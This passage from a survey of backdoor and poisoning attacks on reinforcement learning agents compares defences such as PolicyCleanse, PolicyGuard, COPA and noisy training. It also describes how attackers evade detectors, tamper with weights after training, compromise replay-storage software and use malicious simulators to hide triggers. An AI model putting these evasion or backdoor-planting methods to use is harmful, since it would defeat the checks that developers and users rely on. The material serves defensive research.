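MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a result from the median. For normally distributed results, 1.4826 × MAD is one standard deviation, so a result must be four standard deviations worse than usual to trigger the alarm.

The researchers tested 50 poisoned and 50 unpoisoned agents for each task. PolicyCleanse identified all of them correctly when it repeated the search from several random starting conditions. A single search was less reliable. Within 2,000 rounds of training, at least 36.6% of searches found a trigger for humanoids, but as few as 11.6% did for ants. If searches were independent, a tester would need 25 at the lower rate for a 95% chance of finding the trigger. The low rates come partly from variants of BackdooRL in which the triggered agent stands still or acts at random and so fails less often.

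In the sumo wrestling task, finding a trigger is weaker evidence that the search works well, because the poisoned agents often failed when the opponent did almost anything unusual. Even an untrained opponent could set off the backdoor.

Once the search has found trigger moves, developers with access to the policy's weights can repair it. They record episodes in which those moves make the policy fail, replace its bad actions with better ones, and retrain it on a mixture of corrected and normal episodes. In every task, the repaired agents' win rate against the trigger was at least 3% higher than that of agents repaired with the method from the original BackdooRL study. Detection typically took two to three hours on one graphics processor, and repair took about two more hours.

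An attacker who knows about PolicyCleanse can avoid it by making the triggered policy fail more slowly. *PolicyCleanse* tests one such attack in each of four games, and all four evade detection. However, the backdoors' success falls by more than 19.6%, and they take 14% to 59% more steps to make the agent fail. The paper argues that slower failure would also give people time to intervene. That is plausible for a supervised robot, but much less so for one that works alone.

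The search also works only if the trigger lowers the agent's reward. PNAct's trigger raised the reward, and its harm showed up only in the separate safety cost, so a search for low rewards would lead away from it. To find it, the tester would have to search for high safety costs instead, which requires knowing what kind of harm to look for.

### Planning instead of learning

PolicyCleanse has to train a new network for every search. Plan2Cleanse uses Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method best known from programs that play Go. The program tries a sequence of opponent moves in a simulator, notes how badly the suspect policy does, and spends more of its later attempts on variations of the most damaging sequences. The score of a sequence a₁, …, a_T is the suspect's expected discounted reward with the sign reversed:

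score = −E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(T−1) r_T]

A robot's joints can move in infinitely many ways, so the program can't try every move. At each point it picks either a random move or one closer to the most damaging move so far than to any other it has tried. It then replays promising sequences of moves to confirm that they reliably cause the failure. The tester needs a simulator and the ability to query the policy, but doesn't need the policy's weights.

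Chen and colleagues compared this search with random moves and with PolicyCleanse, allowing each up to 1,000 episodes. They tested ten poisoned policies per environment, including policies for a simulated mobile network in which one phone sends the trigger. The figures are the average share of searches that found a trigger:

| Task | Random moves | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
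| Ants racing to a goal | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Humanoids racing to a goal | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Mobile network, backdoor responds almost every time | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Mobile network, backdoor responds fairly often | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Mobile network, backdoor rarely responds | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

None of the searches flagged an unpoisoned policy. The ant task is a weak test of PolicyCleanse, since random moves did almost as well. The comparison also depends on the limit of 1,000 episodes. With 3,000 episodes, the original PolicyCleanse experiments found triggers in about 80% of searches against humanoids.

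Plan2Cleanse can also protect a policy in deployment. When an opponent's move is close to a known trigger move, it simulates several alternative responses and uses the best. Against the trigger, this raised the humanoid's win rate from 34.7% to 53.3%, compared with 39.7% after repair with PolicyCleanse. An unpoisoned humanoid won 47.0%, so planning ahead probably improved the agent's play in general as well as countering the backdoor. For the ants, PolicyCleanse did better, with a win rate of 40.3% compared with 31.3% for Plan2Cleanse.

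Finding each replacement action for a humanoid took about 2,000 simulated steps. The mobile network needed only 50, and the program took 26 milliseconds per action, which was fast enough for that task. A robot would need an equally fast simulator that closely matched the real world for at least the next few moments.

To find patches on a game screen, Plan2Cleanse instead divides each frame into 49 squares, paints over them one at a time and notes when exactly one square changes the policy's action. In four tests with different patches, that square held the patch in 70% to 94% of such frames. However, a tenth of the frames in these tests already contained the patch, and a tester who has only clean frames before release would have no patch to locate.

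Those percentages also rest on little evidence. In one test, only 15 of 1,000 frames gave a usable result, and 14 of them pointed to the right square. An unpoisoned policy gave 18 usable frames, nine of which pointed to the same square. Chen and colleagues treat the first result as a detection and the second as none, but a difference of five frames leaves considerable room for error.

### Looking inside the network

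A network's internal activations may change when a trigger appears, even if the trigger looks ordinary on the screen. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* tested this in Ashcraft and Karra's lava grid, again with a cross of lava squares as the trigger.

The researchers recorded the activations of 64 neurons in the policy network during 10,000 episodes without the trigger. For each neuron, they set a normal range, for example from the 2nd to the 98th percentile. In a new episode, the detector counts the activations that fall outside these ranges and raises an alarm if the count exceeds a threshold. The calculation is fast enough to run while the agent is acting, but it requires access to the network's internal activations.

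The best detector found 92% of the episodes with a trigger and raised a false alarm in 3% of the others. The researchers selected it from 720 combinations, nine detectors with 80 thresholds each, and could do so only because they had episodes with the trigger. Developers without such episodes could use clean data to choose a threshold that gives few false alarms, but they wouldn't know how many triggers it misses. The results also come from a single poisoned agent, and another agent might respond to its trigger with neurons that each look normal on their own.

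The *BIRD* method (2023) goes further and changes the network. According to Chen and colleagues, it removes neurons that are sensitive to the backdoor and then retrains the policy. In their Atari tests, it restored a poisoned Pong agent's average score to 0.96. To use BIRD, developers need the network's weights and clean data.

Another approach is to learn what poisoned networks have in common. TrojAI, a programme run by the American research agency IARPA and the standards institute NIST, gave participants 300 agents for training and testing such detectors. *Universal Trojan Signatures in Reinforcement Learning* (Acharya, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector that measures how much small changes in the observation alter an agent's estimates of its actions' advantages. A classifier trained on labelled examples then gives the probability that a new agent is poisoned.

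*Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* reports that this detector succeeded in two TrojAI rounds, LavaWorld in July 2023 and Randomized LavaWorld in August 2023, but gives no scores. It also argues that few users would have the resources to train hundreds of agents to check one. The classifier learns from backdoors that already exist, so its success in the competition is weak evidence that it would recognise a new type.

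### Monitoring each step during use

*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) tries to detect a backdoor within a few steps of its activation. Its monitor receives only observations and actions. The monitor uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and a measure of its uncertainty, which is low near its training examples and high far from them.

The developers first record 20,000 episodes in a clean environment, then train the model to predict an episode's final reward from its observations and actions, which a neural network summarises step by step. In deployment, the model's uncertainty about the latest step serves as the alarm signal. Calculating this uncertainty requires a complete episode, but the current one is still unfinished, so PolicyGuard joins its history to the endings of many recorded episodes, calculates the uncertainty for each combination and averages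 the middle half of the results.

Guo and Huang prove that triggered steps have a higher expected uncertainty than normal ones. But the proof assumes that the network's summary of a triggered step lies farther from the clean examples than its summary of a normal step. This assumption is most of what a user would want proved, so the evidence for the method has to come from its experiments.

They measure accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. They tested three Atari games with TrojDRL patches and four contests with BackdooRL triggers. In a second set of tests, they replaced the learned backdoor with an "if" statement that switches to a separate, failing policy when the trigger appears:

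| Method | Learned backdoor: patch | Learned backdoor: opponent | "If" statement: patch | "If" statement: opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard | 0.856 | 0.859 | 0.868 | 0.878 |
| SHINE | 0.819 | 0.796 | 0.826 | 0.810 |
| PolicyCleanse | – | 0.718 | – | 0.503 |
| STRIP | 0.900 | – | 0.482 | – |

STRIP, a method from image classification, did best against learned patches, but it needs the policy's action probabilities and did no better than chance against the "if" statement. PolicyCleanse also failed against the "if" statement. Guo and Huang attribute this to the lack of any learned behaviour for an optimisation to work on. But PolicyCleanse doesn't use the suspect network's gradients, so a likelier reason is that an exact rule gives no partial response to near matches that could guide the search.

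*SHINE* (2024) identifies the steps in an episode that a trigger has affected, reconstructs the trigger and retrains the policy to ignore it. It needs complete episodes, so it can't stop a failure in progress. Chen and colleagues could not reproduce its published improvements in Atari games, even with the official code and advice from SHINE's first author. The results in the table don't settle whether the retraining works, because Guo and Huang measured how well SHINE identified triggered steps, not how well the retrained policy played.

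PolicyGuard also detected Q-Incept, the attack that keeps all rewards within their normal range. In Pong it flagged 75.3% of triggered steps and 10.1% of normal ones, and in Breakout it flagged 79.6% and 9.7%. The tests covered only the first four steps after the trigger appeared. The Atari agents usually needed at least seven bad steps in a row to fail, so detection in those four steps leaves time to act. The chance of missing all four in Pong would be about 0.4% if detections were independent, but it is probably higher, because whatever makes one step look normal will often make the next one look normal too.

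To see whether an attacker could evade the monitor, Guo and Huang chose harmful actions that the model rated as normal and tried to train them into a backdoored agent. The agent learned the backdoor only when more than 40% of the training data was poisoned, and then it played noticeably worse without the trigger and the monitor's uncertainty rose. They tested this in only two contests, so another attacker might find a better trade-off.

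PolicyGuard raises an alarm but doesn't choose a safe action. In the motorway example, where no single action is safe in every situation, the developers would still have to decide what the car should do next.

### False alarms, missed attacks and normal performance

The published error rates refer to different things. PolicyCleanse judges a whole policy, the activation detector judges an episode and PolicyGuard judges a single step:

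| Method | What it judges | False alarms | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyCleanse, several searches | A policy | 0 of 50 per task | 0 of 50 per task |
| Plan2Cleanse, opponent triggers | A policy, in one search | None reported | 0.3–26.5% |
| Neural activations | An episode | 3% | 8% |
| PolicyGuard against Q-Incept | A step | 9.7–10.1% | 20.4–24.7% |

A reader can't rank the methods from these figures because the attacks and tasks also differ. The zeros are uncertain too. By the formula for a clean record, a method with 0 false alarms in 50 unpoisoned policies could still have a true false-alarm rate of almost 6%.

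A check before release can tolerate some false alarms, since developers can examine a suspect policy again. But in deployment, a false-alarm rate of 10% per step produces about 20 false alarms in an episode of 200 normal steps, and a robot that stopped at each one would hardly be able to work.

Rare attacks make the problem worse. If the trigger appears in one of every 1,000 episodes, the activation detector would raise about 0.9 correct alarms and 30 false ones per 1,000 episodes, so only about 3% of its alarms would be real. Operators who had dealt with dozens of false alarms might well ignore the next alarm.

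Sanitisation and repair raise no alarms, but they can make a policy worse at its normal task. Chen and colleagues measured this in two Atari games, using a patch of 3 by 3 pixels. The Pong scores again run from −1 to 1:

| Defence | Pong, with patch | Pong, no patch | Breakout, with patch | Breakout, no patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 1.00 | 16.3 | 22.9 |
| Sanitisation | 0.97 | 0.97 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
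| BIRD | 0.96 | 0.96 | 19.9 | 19.9 |
| Neural Cleanse | −0.04 | 0.87 | 6.5 | 8.2 |
| Plan2Cleanse | 0.95 | 1.00 | 20.5 | 22.9 |

In Breakout without the patch, sanitisation lowered the normal score by about 6% and BIRD lowered it by about 13%. Neural Cleanse, another method from image classification, lowered it by almost two thirds and didn't remove the backdoor. Plan2Cleanse didn't reduce the score because it does not intervene unless it detects a trigger.

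The scores for sanitisation are identical with and without the patch, as expected if the projection removes the patch completely and the games start from the same conditions. BIRD's scores are also identical, including the standard deviations, which is harder to explain because its network still receives the patch. The match could be a copying error, so BIRD's result with the patch deserves some caution.

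### Where the clean data come from

All these methods need some access to an environment that behaves honestly:

| Method | Access to weights | Data or environment used |
|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation | No | 12,000–32,768 clean observations for Atari |
| PolicyCleanse | For repair | An environment to search in, and 10,000–100,000 normal episodes for repair |
| Plan2Cleanse | No | A simulator, before release and in deployment |
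| Neural activations | Yes | 10,000 clean episodes |
| BIRD | Yes | 30,000–50,000 steps for Atari |
| SHINE | Yes | Complete episodes |
| PolicyGuard | No | 20,000 clean episodes |

Chen and colleagues list PolicyCleanse and SHINE as needing no clean data, whereas Guo and Huang say that both assume a clean environment. The two descriptions are compatible for PolicyCleanse, at least before any repair. It can start a search without a stored dataset, but the search is useful only if the environment's feedback is accurate.

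If the policy was trained in a malicious simulator, the same simulator can't supply what these methods need. Suppose a Daze-style simulator keeps adding a white patch of 3 by 3 pixels to 1% of the observations while developers record "clean" data. If the corner is normally black, with 0 for black and 1 for white, the variance along the direction of the patch rises from zero to

9 × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.09

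Much of a game screen hardly changes, so the trigger's direction would rank well above thousands of others. A projection that keeps 20,000 of about 28,000 directions, as in one of the Breakout tests, would very probably keep the trigger. PolicyGuard and the activation detector would likewise learn from the contaminated episodes to treat the trigger as normal.

Searching for triggers in the malicious simulator is no safer, because the simulator could intercept the target action, as Daze does in training. The policy would then try to swerve, but the simulated car would stay in its lane and the search would record the trigger as harmless.

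Developers could record clean data on the real robot instead, but some methods need a lot of it. PolicyGuard uses 20,000 episodes of up to 200 steps each, or up to four million steps in total. A robot that makes ten decisions per second would need 111 hours to record that many continuously. Recording 32,768 observations for sanitisation at the same speed would take less than an hour, but observations taken so close together would be very similar, so more might be needed.

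Data from a second, trusted simulator would be cheaper, but the monitor might then flag normal observations in deployment as unusual. Guo and Huang list this as a limitation and note that they tested PolicyGuard only in simulation. Accuracy dropped sharply when they added more than a moderate level of random noise to the observations.

### Backdoors inserted after training

An attacker can also wait until an honest developer has finished training a policy and then alter its weights. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) describes one such attack, called InfrectroRL. The attacker obtains the policy, changes a small number of weights so that a trigger leads to the target action, and uploads the altered version to a public repository under a similar name. The attacker needs the weights but no training data, and the change takes minutes of computing time, while training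 takes hours or days.

Nobody tampered with the training data, rewards or simulator, so inspecting them would find nothing wrong. Certified training, which limits how much false data can change what an agent learns, would not help either, because the attacker changes the policy after training ends. Comparing the file with the original developer's copy would reveal the change, if the user knows which copy is the original and can get it from a source the attacker doesn't control.

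Methods that examine the finished policy can in principle still work, because they don't depend on how the backdoor got there. But later attacks have defeated some defences whose designers presented them as universal. Vyas and colleagues report that InfrectroRL evaded BIRD and SHINE in Atari games. Its trigger consists of pixels with fixed values, so sanitisation might remove it if those pixels never change in normal play.

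Their second attack, TrojanentRL, is built into the software that stores an agent's experience during training. Any policy trained with that software acquires the backdoor, even if the developers start again with a new network. Vyas and colleagues argue that the attack therefore survives every defence that retrains the policy, including BIRD and SHINE. This holds only if the developers use the same compromised software for the repair. Retraining with a clean version would not reintroduce the backdoor, but the developers would first have to suspect a component that few people inspect.

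## How can training and testing be made to withstand false observations?

Most ways of checking a finished policy need uncorrupted observations for comparison. Developers can also limit the effect of false observations during training and testing. The main approach is to combine several sources, such as sensors, groups of data or simulators, so that an attacker has to corrupt about half of them to control the result. This only works if the sources don't share a weakness.

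### Five sensors and a median

Suppose a lorry is 30 metres ahead of a car with five distance sensors. Honest sensors read between 29 and 31 metres, and the car uses the median, the third of the five readings in order of size:

| False readings | Example | Median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29, 29.5, 30, 30.5, 31 | 30 |
| Two | 29, 30, 31, 500, 500 | 31 |
| Three | 29, 31, 500, 500, 500 | 500 |

If the highest honest reading is 31, the median of five readings can exceed 31 only if at least three of them do. Two false readings therefore can't push the median outside the range of the honest ones, however extreme they are, though an attacker can still move it within that range. An average offers much less protection. Four honest readings of 30 and one false reading of 500 average 124.

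With p sensors, the median tolerates q false readings if 2q < p. If jamming also removes m readings, the condition becomes 2q < p − m, so five sensors can tolerate two missing readings and one false one.

The sensors don't all have to measure the same thing. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, studied a system whose state x and sensor readings y follow

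x_{t+1} = A x_t

y_t = C x_t + e_t

The matrix A describes how the state changes, and C describes how each sensor responds to it. The entries of e_t are zero for honest sensors and can be anything for compromised ones. A computer can always recover the true state after T steps, despite q compromised sensors, exactly when every non-zero difference z between two possible states satisfies

|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CA^{T−1}z)| > 2q

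Here supp(Cz) is the set of sensors whose readings differ between the two states. If only 2q sensors differ, an attacker who falsifies half of them makes both states equally plausible. Since there are only p sensors, q must be less than p/2. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all systems of this form reach the maximum, which is two compromised sensors when there are five.

Real sensors can easily be an exception, because each one usually measures a single quantity. Suppose a car has two position sensors and three speedometers. If two states differ only in position, only the position sensors can tell them apart. Guaranteed correction of q false readings requires more than 2q such sensors, so the car can't always correct even one false position reading, although it has five sensors in total. Developers therefore have to count the sensors that could reveal each kind of error.

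To find the true state, the computer looks for the smallest set of compromised sensors that would explain all the readings. This is easy with five sensors, which have only 32 subsets, but the general problem is NP-hard, so no fast method is known for large systems. Fawzi and colleagues also give a faster approximation, but it may correct for fewer compromised sensors. Their theorem concerns ordinary control systems, not learning agents, and assumes that the dynamics are linear and known exactly, that readings from uncompromised sensors contain no noise, and that the same sensors stay compromised throughout.

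The limit is on the number of compromised sensors, but a single attack can compromise several at once. For example, five satellite receivers may all accept the same spoofed signal. If an attacker has an independent 10% chance of compromising each of five sensors, the chance of compromising at least three is 0.86%. If a shared weakness adds a 1% chance of compromising all five together, the chance of compromising at least three rises to 1.8%.

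Combining a camera, lidar and radar reduces the risk from false observations but requires extra hardware and calibration. It offers less protection against physical triggers, such as a printed patch on the floor, because the patch is really there and cameras record it accurately.

### Votes between policies

Extra sensors also don't help if someone edits the stored data after collection. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*, therefore apply majority voting to policies. Their method, for offline reinforcement learning, has three steps:

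1. Assign each trajectory, the record of one episode, to one of u groups by a rule that depends only on that trajectory. For Atari games, the rule adds up all the pixel values, divides the total by u and uses the remainder as the group number.
2. Train a separate policy on each group.
3. In deployment, let all the policies vote and take the action with the most votes.

An attacker who adds or removes one trajectory changes only one group, and therefore at most one vote. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, because the old and new versions may belong to different groups.

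Suppose 11 policies vote on what the car should do at a blocked road:

| Votes changed by the attacker | Brake | Go | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 3 | Brake |
| 1 | 7 | 4 | Brake |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | Brake |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | Go |

The car still brakes if the attacker adds any two trajectories or replaces any one. In general, K changes can't alter the result if the winning action leads by more than 2K votes, since each changed vote can reduce the lead by two.

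The certificate also works for developers who have only the poisoned dataset. If the vote withstands two changes to that dataset, a clean dataset two changes away would have produced the same action. The certificate doesn't show that the action is safe, because policies trained on clean data can also make mistakes.

Wu and colleagues tested COPA on Freeway, in which the agent crosses a busy road, on Breakout, and on Highway, a driving simulation. These are the results for policies trained as deep Q-networks, with a separate vote at each step:

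| Task | Average changes tolerated, 30 groups | Average changes tolerated, 50 groups | Normal return, one policy | Normal return, 50 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 9.9 | 16.8 | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| Highway | 4.4 | 7.2 | 28.9 | 29.1 |
| Breakout | 1.1 | 2.1 | 97.6 | 60.3 |

The Freeway agent moves forward most of the time, so its policies usually agree. In Breakout the paddle often has to change direction, so the policies can disagree more often. The single Breakout policy's return had a standard deviation of 117, so it is uncertain how much voting lowers the return in that game.

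Wu and colleagues also tried adding up votes over several recent steps. With a window of four steps, the average tolerance in Freeway rose slightly to 17.2. But the normal return in Highway fell from 29.1 to 13.4, because the car has to react quickly and the older votes were based on earlier traffic.

Fifty policies can tolerate at most 25 changes, however large the dataset is. The Freeway dataset had 121,892 trajectories, so this limit is only about 0.02% of them. Splitting the data into more groups raises the limit, but each policy then learns from less data. Computing time also increases. With a version that chooses its voting window at each step, running a Freeway episode with 50 policies took 79 seconds instead of 2.5.

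COPA is suited to defending against an attacker who contributes a few false trajectories to a large collection, but not one who falsifies a sensor throughout data collection, because all 50 policies would then learn from false readings and could agree on the same wrong action. An attacker who alters one observation in each of 26 trajectories also exceeds COPA's limit, even though almost all the data remain accurate.

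### Adding noise during training

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, limit the influence of each record by adding random noise to the training updates. The technique comes from differential privacy, which limits how much an outsider can learn about any one person from published statistics. Let M(D) be the policy that training produces from dataset D, and let D̃ differ from D by at most r records. For every set S of possible policies, the method guarantees that

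Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D̃) ∈ S] + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ mean that the two datasets produce more similar policies. If the total reward always lies between 0 and b, this implies a lower limit on the poisoned policy's expected return J(π̃):

J(π̃) ≥ e^{−ε} (J(π) − bδ)

If δ is negligible and ε is 0.69, the poisoned policy keeps at least half the return that the same noisy training would achieve on clean data. ε grows with the number of changed records, r, which weakens the guarantee. Adding more noise strengthens the guarantee but reduces normal performance.

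The method also certifies individual actions by training 50 noisy policies and letting them vote. These are the results for deep Q-networks:

| Game | Training method | Normal return | Average changed trajectories tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | No defence | 20.1 | – |
| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| Freeway | Noise level 2 | 16.6 | 58.7 |
| Freeway | Noise level 3 | 16.0 | 102.4 |
| Breakout | No defence | 385.4 | – |
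| Breakout | COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 |
| Breakout | Noise level 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.6 |
| Breakout | Noise level 2 | 268.4 | 16.9 |

At a similar normal return, noisy training tolerated almost six times as many changes as COPA in Freeway but only slightly more in Breakout. The Freeway comparison may put COPA at a disadvantage because Liu and colleagues divided 976 trajectories into 50 groups, or about 20 per policy. In the original experiment, COPA had over 2,400 per policy and tolerated 16.8 changes on average.

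Their main result is that an agent trained in Freeway keeps at least half its return with 7.17% of the trajectories poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. The two percentages seem to refer to datasets of different sizes. In a dataset of 976 trajectories, 7.17% is 70 trajectories, but 0.008% is less than a tenth of one, so COPA's percentage makes sense only for its original dataset, where it is about ten trajectories. Measured in trajectories, the improvement is therefore closer to sevenfold than to the 900-fold obtained by comparing the percentages.

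Unlike COPA, noisy training works with continuous actions and can certify the return in environments with randomness. In Half Cheetah, the strongest noise reduced the normal return from 96.5 to 83.4. The guarantee covers average return, so a certified policy could keep half its reward and still crash often.

Of these methods, noisy training gives the strongest certificate for reinforcement learning. Two papers from 2026 extend the voting approach to other kinds of learning. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses each model's internal workings to calculate how many false labels would change its vote. In some cases, this gave stronger guarantees with ten groups than voting without that information gave with 1,000, which would greatly reduce the computation needed. But the method assumes that only the labels are false,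 so it doesn't cover false observations.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) calculates how many poisoned examples an attacker would need to make a language model produce a particular harmful output. It reports certificates for the tool calls of language-model agents when 0.5% of the data is poisoned. The same kind of calculation is useful for a car. Suppose six policies vote to brake, five to slow down and none to accelerate, and ties go to the gentler action. Changing one vote can turn braking into slowing down, but the attacker must change five to make the car accelerate. To calculate its limit on return, COPA similarly lists every action that a given number of changes could produce at each step.

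### Random and adversarial corruption

Other researchers test whether an offline agent can still learn well when much of its data is false, without trying to prove a limit. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) corrupts 30% of the records in its main experiments. For random corruption of observations, it replaces the recorded state s with

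ŝ = s + λ · std(S)

where std(S) is the standard deviation of each reading across the dataset, and each entry of λ is a random number between −ε and ε. For adversarial corruption, the researchers first train an ordinary agent and use its action values to find damaging changes.

*ADG* (2025), which uses a diffusion model to recover a cleaner dataset before training, also tests both kinds of corruption, with a corruption rate of 30% and a scale of 1. If ε is 1, random changes cancel out on average and increase a reading's variance by about 10%. A straight line fitted to the altered readings would be about 9% too shallow. Within the same limits, an attacker can push every altered reading in the same direction, which shifts the average by 0.3 standard deviations, or choose a different direction for each record to distort one particular decision. A method that withstands random corruption may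 therefore fail against an attacker.

Earlier work had found that corruption does more harm when data are scarce, so *ADG* repeats some experiments with only 10% or 1% of the original data. Each experiment uses four training runs, which is few for judging how often a method fails.

These corruption rates are far higher than those in the certificates, but the results apply only to the attacks tested. The sharpness-aware study calculates its adversarial changes from an ordinary agent's action values, so an attacker who adapted to the defended learner might do more damage. A certificate would also cover that attacker if the number of changed records stayed within the certificate's limit.

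### Why robustness in deployment is not enough

Many defences train a policy to keep the same action when an observation changes slightly:

π(s + δ) = π(s) for every change δ no larger than ε

Training a policy to keep the same action when its observations change slightly helps against an attacker who alters observations in deployment, but it doesn't make the original action correct. Suppose a car has learned from an inverted sensor to go when the road is blocked. If training makes that choice stable, the car will also go when a blocked road looks slightly different.

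In principle, the defence could block a backdoor whose trigger is smaller than ε, because a policy that ignores all changes that small can't respond to the trigger. Most triggers in the experiments were much larger. A white patch on a black background changes each of its pixels by the maximum amount, and the foam cross was a solid object.

In their review of related work, Wu and colleagues draw the same distinction between attacks in deployment and poisoned training data. They mention one method that may help with both, which adds adjustable random noise to the network's weights during training. Behzadan and Munir found that it improved resilience in both phases, but it comes with no guarantee.

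### Controlling what enters training

Developers can also reduce the attacker's opportunities before training begins. The four measures below are mostly proposals, supported by what is known about the attacks rather than by trials of the defence:

| Measure | Attacks it addresses | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove inputs that outsiders control and the task doesn't need | Cheap-talk messages, and triggers in those inputs | Finding out what the task needs | Follows from how the attack works |
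| Inspect the simulator's code | Daze and altered dynamics | Expert time, again after each update | Recommended by Rathbun and colleagues |
| Record where data came from | Records that someone replaces or edits after collection | Secure signing, storage and record-keeping | Proposed |
| Retrain in an independently built simulator | Backdoors from the first simulator | A second simulator and another full training run | Proposed |

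Removing an input stops any cheap-talk messages in it from affecting learning. Besides billboards, Lu and colleagues cite tags that outsiders add to items in a recommender system and financial orders placed far from the current price. Engineers could delete such tags from the agent's input. Cutting a billboard out of a camera image is harder, because the same part of the image may also show a pedestrian.

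Developers inspecting a simulator could compare its results with known physics as well as read its code. In the Half Cheetah experiment, Daze interfered with about 3% of all steps. If the affected steps occurred independently, a random sample of 100 steps would have a 95% chance of including at least one. The check would have to use steps from real training, and the developers would need another way to calculate the correct result.

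A provenance record shows which sensor and software produced each trajectory and who has handled it since. A digital signature can reveal later changes to the file, but it can't show that the sensor's readings were accurate. Chen and colleagues describe a supply-chain attack from Liu et al. (2025) in which the attacker supplies agents or environment components and plants a backdoor through legitimate interactions with them. Records of those interactions could be authentic.

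Grouping data by provenance could also make COPA more useful against a compromised sensor. If developers put all the data from one robot into the same group, a sensor attack on that robot would affect only one vote, however many trajectories it falsified. Wu and colleagues grouped trajectories by their contents instead, so their results don't show how well this would work. Attackers could still exploit the same weakness in every robot that has the same vulnerable sensor.

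Huang and colleagues argue that protection will sometimes fail, so a system also has to respond and recover. They propose measuring its resilience by how long it takes to recover, its worst loss of performance before it recovers and any loss that remains afterwards. After an attack, developers can use provenance records to identify which policies need retraining. Good records could also shorten the recovery by helping them find data they can still use.

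Retraining removes a backdoor only if the developers replace the component that caused it, such as the compromised storage software in the TrojanentRL attack by Vyas and colleagues. Switching to another simulator offers no protection if it uses the same storage software or physics engine. Developers should also start with a new network, because training the old one further might leave the backdoor intact.

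Developers could train one policy in each of three independently built simulators, then take the action that most of the policies choose. If one simulator introduced a backdoor into its policy, the other two policies would outvote it whenever they agreed on a safe action. This would require three full training runs, and differences between the simulators that are unrelated to an attack could also make the policies disagree.

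### Separate measurements for the evaluator

An evaluator needs measurements that the policy under test and its usual software can't change. For a car, these could come from an overhead camera and a separate impact sensor that have their own power supply, network and log. Evaluators should control access to that log and prevent anyone from rewriting its entries. These measures protect the score from an attacker who has compromised the car's own records, but not from someone who can access both systems.

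Suppose an attacker has stopped the car's collision sensor from reporting crashes, but an independent camera detects at least half of them. If the camera records no crashes in 3,000 episodes, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the crash rate in the test conditions is at most about 0.2%.

Evaluators can also check physical results by inspecting a bumper for damage or measuring where a robot left its load. These checks take time and may miss brief failures, such as a near collision that leaves no mark. They are a practical response to known attacks, but no measured detection rates exist to compare them with the automatic methods.

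Robust estimators are designed to limit the effect of false records on the score. In the DOPE experiments, some estimators resisted attack much better than others, but the ranking changed between tasks. Another option is to divide the log into groups, calculate each group's average and use the median of those averages. With 11 groups, false records in five of them can't push the result outside the range of the other six groups' averages.

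Taking the median of group averages can also hide real crashes. Suppose a car earns +1 in each of 95 episodes and −10 in each of five crashes, for an average of 0.45. If the evaluator divides the log into 20 groups of five, at most five groups contain a crash, so at least 15 have an average of 1. The median is then 1, the same as for a car that never crashed. Safety evaluators should therefore count crashes separately and investigate each one before deciding that a record is false.
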